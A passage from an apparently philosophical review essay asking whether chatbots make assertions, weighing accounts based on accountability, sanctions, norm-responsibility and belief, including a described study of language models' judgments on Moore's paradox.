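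His phrase combines having reasons to care for oneself, which is a fact about an individual, with recognition, which people give each other. One can exist without the other, and much of the disagreement about chatbots is over which of the two matters.

Schlangen also limits the argument, saying it works at least for theories that define assertion by the speaker's commitment or by a rule speakers must obey. Other theories define assertion by the speaker's attitudes, or as a move that changes what the participants in a conversation take for granted. Under the last kind of theory, a chatbot's answer about Paris is more likely to count as an assertion, provided the chatbot can keep track of what the user already accepts.

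His claim about entitlement seems too strong for a fact like this one. Almotahari (2025) also denies that chatbots assert, but suggests in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that they may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks or some animal signals do. A person who reads a good clock knows the time, although nobody can hold the clock responsible for being right. A user whose chatbot is hardly ever wrong about capitals is in much the same position. The user still has no one to refer a challenger to.

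### Whether retraining is a sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach nearly the same conclusion as Schlangen by setting two requirements for anything that asserts. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those who interact with it must be able to sanction it.

The first requirement can distinguish between two models that produce the same sentence. A base model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has only the function of producing likely text, and it would complete a sentence about the capital of an invented kingdom in the same way. Models that developers fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" in sources, may have acquired the function of describing the world. Butlin and Viebahn think these models come nearest to asserting but fail the second requirement.

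Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that this requirement has three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because people keep track of how far they can trust a chatbot and human ratings shape a model's answers during training. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third. A system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests that a loss of credibility could harm, and they see little reason to think that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

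They support the third condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

If a chatbot tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the user can press a thumbs-down button, and the developer may retrain the model after collecting many such complaints. Schlangen considers whether this holds the chatbot accountable and grants it "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". Retraining does not penalize the copy that gave the wrong answer, and the model that replaces it never gave that answer.

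People's actions can be a sanction even if they take effect in aggregate. When many readers leave a newspaper, for example, the combined loss hurts the publisher. Users who abandon an unreliable chatbot hurt the company in the same way, so they sanction the company rather than the chatbot.

Retraining can nevertheless have one effect that sanctions have on people, which is to make them careful. Suppose that training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, none for saying that it does not know, and −*c* points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is

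*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Someone anxious about their reputation might be about as cautious. The penalty is only a number that changes the model's parameters, and nothing has to be bad for the model for the training to work. So training can supply the care that listeners want before an answer, but not someone who owes them anything after a wrong one.

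The thermometer is also weaker evidence for the third condition than it looks. It recalibrates after enough button presses, even if every reading was correct and the presses came from a child playing. It cannot defend a reading or ask what was wrong with it. People may refuse to call its readings assertions for this reason rather than because it has no interests. A better test case would be a device that had no interests but distinguished good complaints from bad ones, and intuitions about that device are much less clear.

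Two other proposals would give users someone to hold responsible. The first is that a legislature could make the chatbot a legal person, as companies are. Schlangen replies that legal personhood always traces back to human beings, such as a chief executive, and that no chief executive seems willing to accept this responsibility. The second is that the chatbot could be speaking for someone else, as an eight-year-old does when her father sends her to the shop for flour. Williams and Bayne object that with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has the father's role, because no human being decided on the answer. If the chatbot is instead more like a deputy who works out what to say on someone's behalf, it needs the same abilities as any other speaker, so the original question of whether it asserts anything remains.

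### A position that no behaviour can earn

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that capacities are beside the point. He thinks that conversations between people and language models are asymmetric in three ways, however capable the model is:

- Only people enforce correctness. The user determines whether "Paris" is right, by standards that come from human practices.
- Only people bear commitments and accountability. If someone acts on a wrong answer, the consequences fall on the people who relied on it or deployed the model.
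- What an answer counts for depends entirely on what people do with it. An answer that nobody reads has no standing at all.

On this view, a chatbot that answers "Sydney" has produced a false sentence but has not made a mistake, because it had made no commitment that the sentence could breach. Fenoglio therefore considers "hallucination" a misnomer. He also denies that the conventions models form in the naming game are norms in their own right, because whether they count as norms still depends on people.

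Fenoglio writes that the criterion for taking part is "not behavioral but positional". A speaker makes a commitment by occupying a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the loss if they withdraw its entitlements. In his view, neither a model's conversation nor evidence about its inner workings can establish that it occupies such a place. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models could sometimes notice and name known concepts when researchers injected representations of them into the models' internal activity. Fenoglio accepts such findings but denies that they bear on whether a model has committed itself to anything.

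Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could count against his claim, but this does not by itself make it unfalsifiable. A claim about position can be tested against the facts about a practice. A letter of appointment from the league would prove that the spectator is a referee, even though no list of correct calls could. Fenoglio rules out only that a model could gain such a position by becoming more capable, and leaves open whether future institutions could give one to artificial systems. But unless he specifies what those institutions would have to do, it is hard to know what would show him to be wrong.

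A more serious problem is that people become speakers through ordinary treatment, not by appointment. Others ask them for reasons, object to what they say and hold them to their answers. Many users already treat chatbots this way when they correct them. Fenoglio has to maintain that these users are projecting a position onto the chatbot, while a mother who corrects her child is recognising one or helping to create it. To explain the difference, he needs some fact about chatbots and children that makes the treatment appropriate only for children, perhaps that a child will come to bear consequences or to care about being right. If the criterion depends on any such fact, it is no longer purely positional.

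His third condition doesn't supply such a fact, because it applies to people too. A remark that nobody hears changes nothing in a conversation between people either.

Almotahari's argument has a similar weakness. Almotahari argues that cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for each other, a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation into account and speak accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint project owes it in return. A person who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user, and so could not cooperate or assert. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares this feeling to the discomfort of players whose video game rewards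 them for hurting a virtual animal.

This definition makes discursive respect a disposition, so one would expect to look for it in how a chatbot responds to a user's goal. Almotahari instead considers what the user owes the chatbot and concludes that it is nothing, plausibly because nobody can harm a chatbot by slighting it. But a speaker whom nobody could harm might still take great care to answer the right question. So although the closed tab is good evidence that people owe chatbots no courtesy, it is much weaker evidence about whether chatbots assert anything.

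### Responding to norms without owning them

Leighton begins with what the models do and concludes that they already take part in linguistic practice, though not as responsible speakers. Leighton calls them "norm-sensitive" because they follow norms and adjust when they have broken one, but not "norm-responsible", because they do not recognise themselves as bound by the norms or treat their claims as their own. The answer about Paris can function as a claim in a conversation, but the developers, deployers and users are responsible for it.

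In one of Leighton's examples, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees and apologises. Leighton calls this adjustment without ownership. If the user asks again in a new conversation, the model may still answer "Sydney".

An apology after a correction does not show whether a system is sensitive to norms in this sense or merely conforms to them, because a system that agreed with every correction would give the same apology. As with the vegetarian menu, a true but irrelevant objection would tell the two apart. Suppose a user says that Versailles is the real capital because the French parliament meets there to amend the constitution. A system that responded to reasons would keep "Paris" as its answer, while one that only reproduced the way people accept corrections would give it up.

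The second system could be said to just conform to the norm that speakers should withdraw claims only for good reasons, but so could a careful person, and the first three tests of participation mostly measure conformity to that norm. Responsiveness without ownership is therefore mere conformance if the system accepts any correction, but not if it accepts only sound ones. Leighton's example cannot show which kind of responsiveness the model has, because the correction in it is sound.

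Leighton argues that step-by-step reasoning and long-term memory don't give models ownership of their claims, because they only add more text for the model to draw on. A model that owned its claims would identify earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving contradictions by defending, revising or retracting its claims. Leighton says current systems don't do this. A model may conclude that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in the next, without any pressure to reconcile the two.

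All three requirements concern behaviour, so an experimenter could test them, for example by showing a model two of its own conflicting answers and tracking what it did over several weeks. Leighton cites no such experiment. The paper describes the lack of ownership as a conceptual matter that better training will not overcome, but it also restricts the analysis to current architectures and makes no claim about what artificial systems could never achieve. If ownership consists in meeting the three requirements, the more restricted claim is the right one.

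Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov, in *Semi-Participants*, also place models partway to full participation. A semi-participant uses the words that a practice has produced, whereas a full participant helps to create, negotiate and repair its norms. The two differ in reflexivity, the ability to revise one's own objectives. Some models improve by evaluating their own outputs, but by standards that others have set. A semi-participant can thus call Paris the capital of France, while a full participant could also help decide whether "capital" should mean the city that a constitution names or the city where the government sits, which are different cities in the Netherlands.

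This is close to Schlangen's idea of participation, and it usefully allows for progress. But reflexivity is a very demanding dividing line, since most people never renegotiate the meaning of "capital". They could join such a negotiation if one arose, but a current assistant can also set out the arguments for either definition. The remaining difference is whether anyone would count the assistant's view when deciding the matter, which is again a question of standing.

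### Saying and believing

A chatbot might fail to assert that Paris is the capital of France because it lacks that belief. Many theories require a speaker to be able to believe what they say, since even a liar says something they could have believed. Williams and Bayne think models may have states somewhat like beliefs. They cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two Llama models, in which a pattern of internal activity differed between true and false statements. When the researchers shifted the activity along this pattern, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

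A separate question is whether models understand that asserting something commits the speaker to believing it. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true at once, because it often rains without a person knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert the sentence, because the speaker would be presenting themselves as believing that it is raining while denying that they believe it.

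Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. They added "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't" to 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed", and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say each resulting sentence. The models accepted sentences with "but that's okay" most often, those with "but I don't believe that" less often and those with "but it isn't" least often, the same order in which people rank them. The only exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 with its reasoning mode on.

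Rewording the sentence did not make any of the four model families accept it more often, but changing what Robin was doing made a large difference. The models therefore had not simply memorised a bad string of words. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible in that setting. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models accepted each sentence in the classroom.

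| Sentence | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's kind, with the first half read from the worksheet | +40 | +53 |
| Moore's kind, with nothing read: "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | +10 | −4 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +15 | +6 |

The models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud, and did not just become more lenient in a classroom.

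Zheng and colleagues then examined how the models reached these judgments. In a standard theory of communication, a listener interprets an utterance *u* by working out in which situations *s* a speaker would say it:

P(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(speaker says *u* in *s*).

If a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, a listener who hears *u* should rule that situation out. In separate questions, the researchers asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and which situations Robin might be in after saying a Moorean sentence. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most models answered that Robin would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" and would instead call it unsafe. Yet when given that sentence, the same models often answered that Robin could be in this situation.

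With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own account of the speaker should have ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they accepted 2% to 34%. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode were consistent in every situation. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

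The classroom result is better evidence than the inconsistency. The researchers did not ask people the second set of questions, and people may not be consistent about Robin either. Someone who has studied philosophy would also recall Moore's name, and that would not mean they understood the requirement any less. The experiment also left out the largest proprietary models. It does establish that fairly small models can tell when someone else's assertion requires a belief.

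It does not show that models apply the requirement to themselves, because every sentence was Robin's. A chatbot that answers "The capital of France is Paris" and later tells the user that it has no beliefs has produced one of Moore's sentences over two turns. On Schlangen's view the two replies don't clash, because the chatbot is always in the position of Robin reading from the worksheet. If the answer was an assertion, the chatbot owes the user an explanation, and an experimenter could ask for one.

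### Toddlers

Williams and Bayne take a middle position and call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots to a toddler who, when asked about their day, answers "zoo!" The toddler seems to be telling the listener something, but may only half understand the word, has a limited grasp of what other people know, and has no reputation to protect. They think the ability to assert develops gradually and unevenly, and that a toddler has part of it.

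In their view, a chatbot also meets part of what full assertion requires, though not the same part as a toddler. It has a firmer grasp of many words than a toddler does, and comes much closer to adults in defending, explaining and retracting what it says, but it isn't open to sanctions in the full sense. They suspect, without taking a firm position, that toddlers are nearer to full assertion than chatbots are. They also reject the suggestion that users are only playing make-believe with a chatbot, because this would treat it as no different from a pocket calculator.

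Green and Michel, whom they quote, object that asserting and promising do not come in degrees. The two sides may be talking about different things, since a speaker's abilities can be partial while other people either hold the speaker to a claim or do not. Similarly, the abilities a person needs to sign a contract develop over years, but the law sets an age at which the signature starts to bind. "Proto-asserter" is a reasonable description of a chatbot's abilities, but whether anyone should hold the chatbot to its answer about Paris is a separate question.

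Toddlers pose a problem for accounts that depend on sanctions. Losing credibility does not seriously harm a two-year-old, so toddlers fail Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. Almotahari accepts this consequence and says that adults manage very young children rather than blame them, so children assert only in a loose, everyday sense. Schlangen can say that a toddler is a person, but being a person is not enough for commitment, because a parent who hears "zoo!" on a day spent at home will hardly hold the child to it.

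Adults do, however, give toddlers the standing of speakers before the toddlers have the abilities of speakers, and this treatment helps them acquire those abilities. The German mother who kept asking until her child said "Tasse", for example, treated an unintelligible sound as an attempt at a word. Standing and capacity therefore depend on each other in human development, and neither Fenoglio's purely positional criterion nor a list of abilities describes the whole process.

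Children are treated as speakers before they can explain or defend what they say, whereas chatbots can already do both and most philosophers still deny them the standing of a speaker. Users informally give chatbots some of that standing when they ask for reasons or object, but this doesn't help a chatbot develop as it helps a child. A child who hears "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" can use the correction the next time she names the animal. A user who corrects "Sydney" changes the rest of that conversation, but only the developer can decide whether the correction will change anything else.
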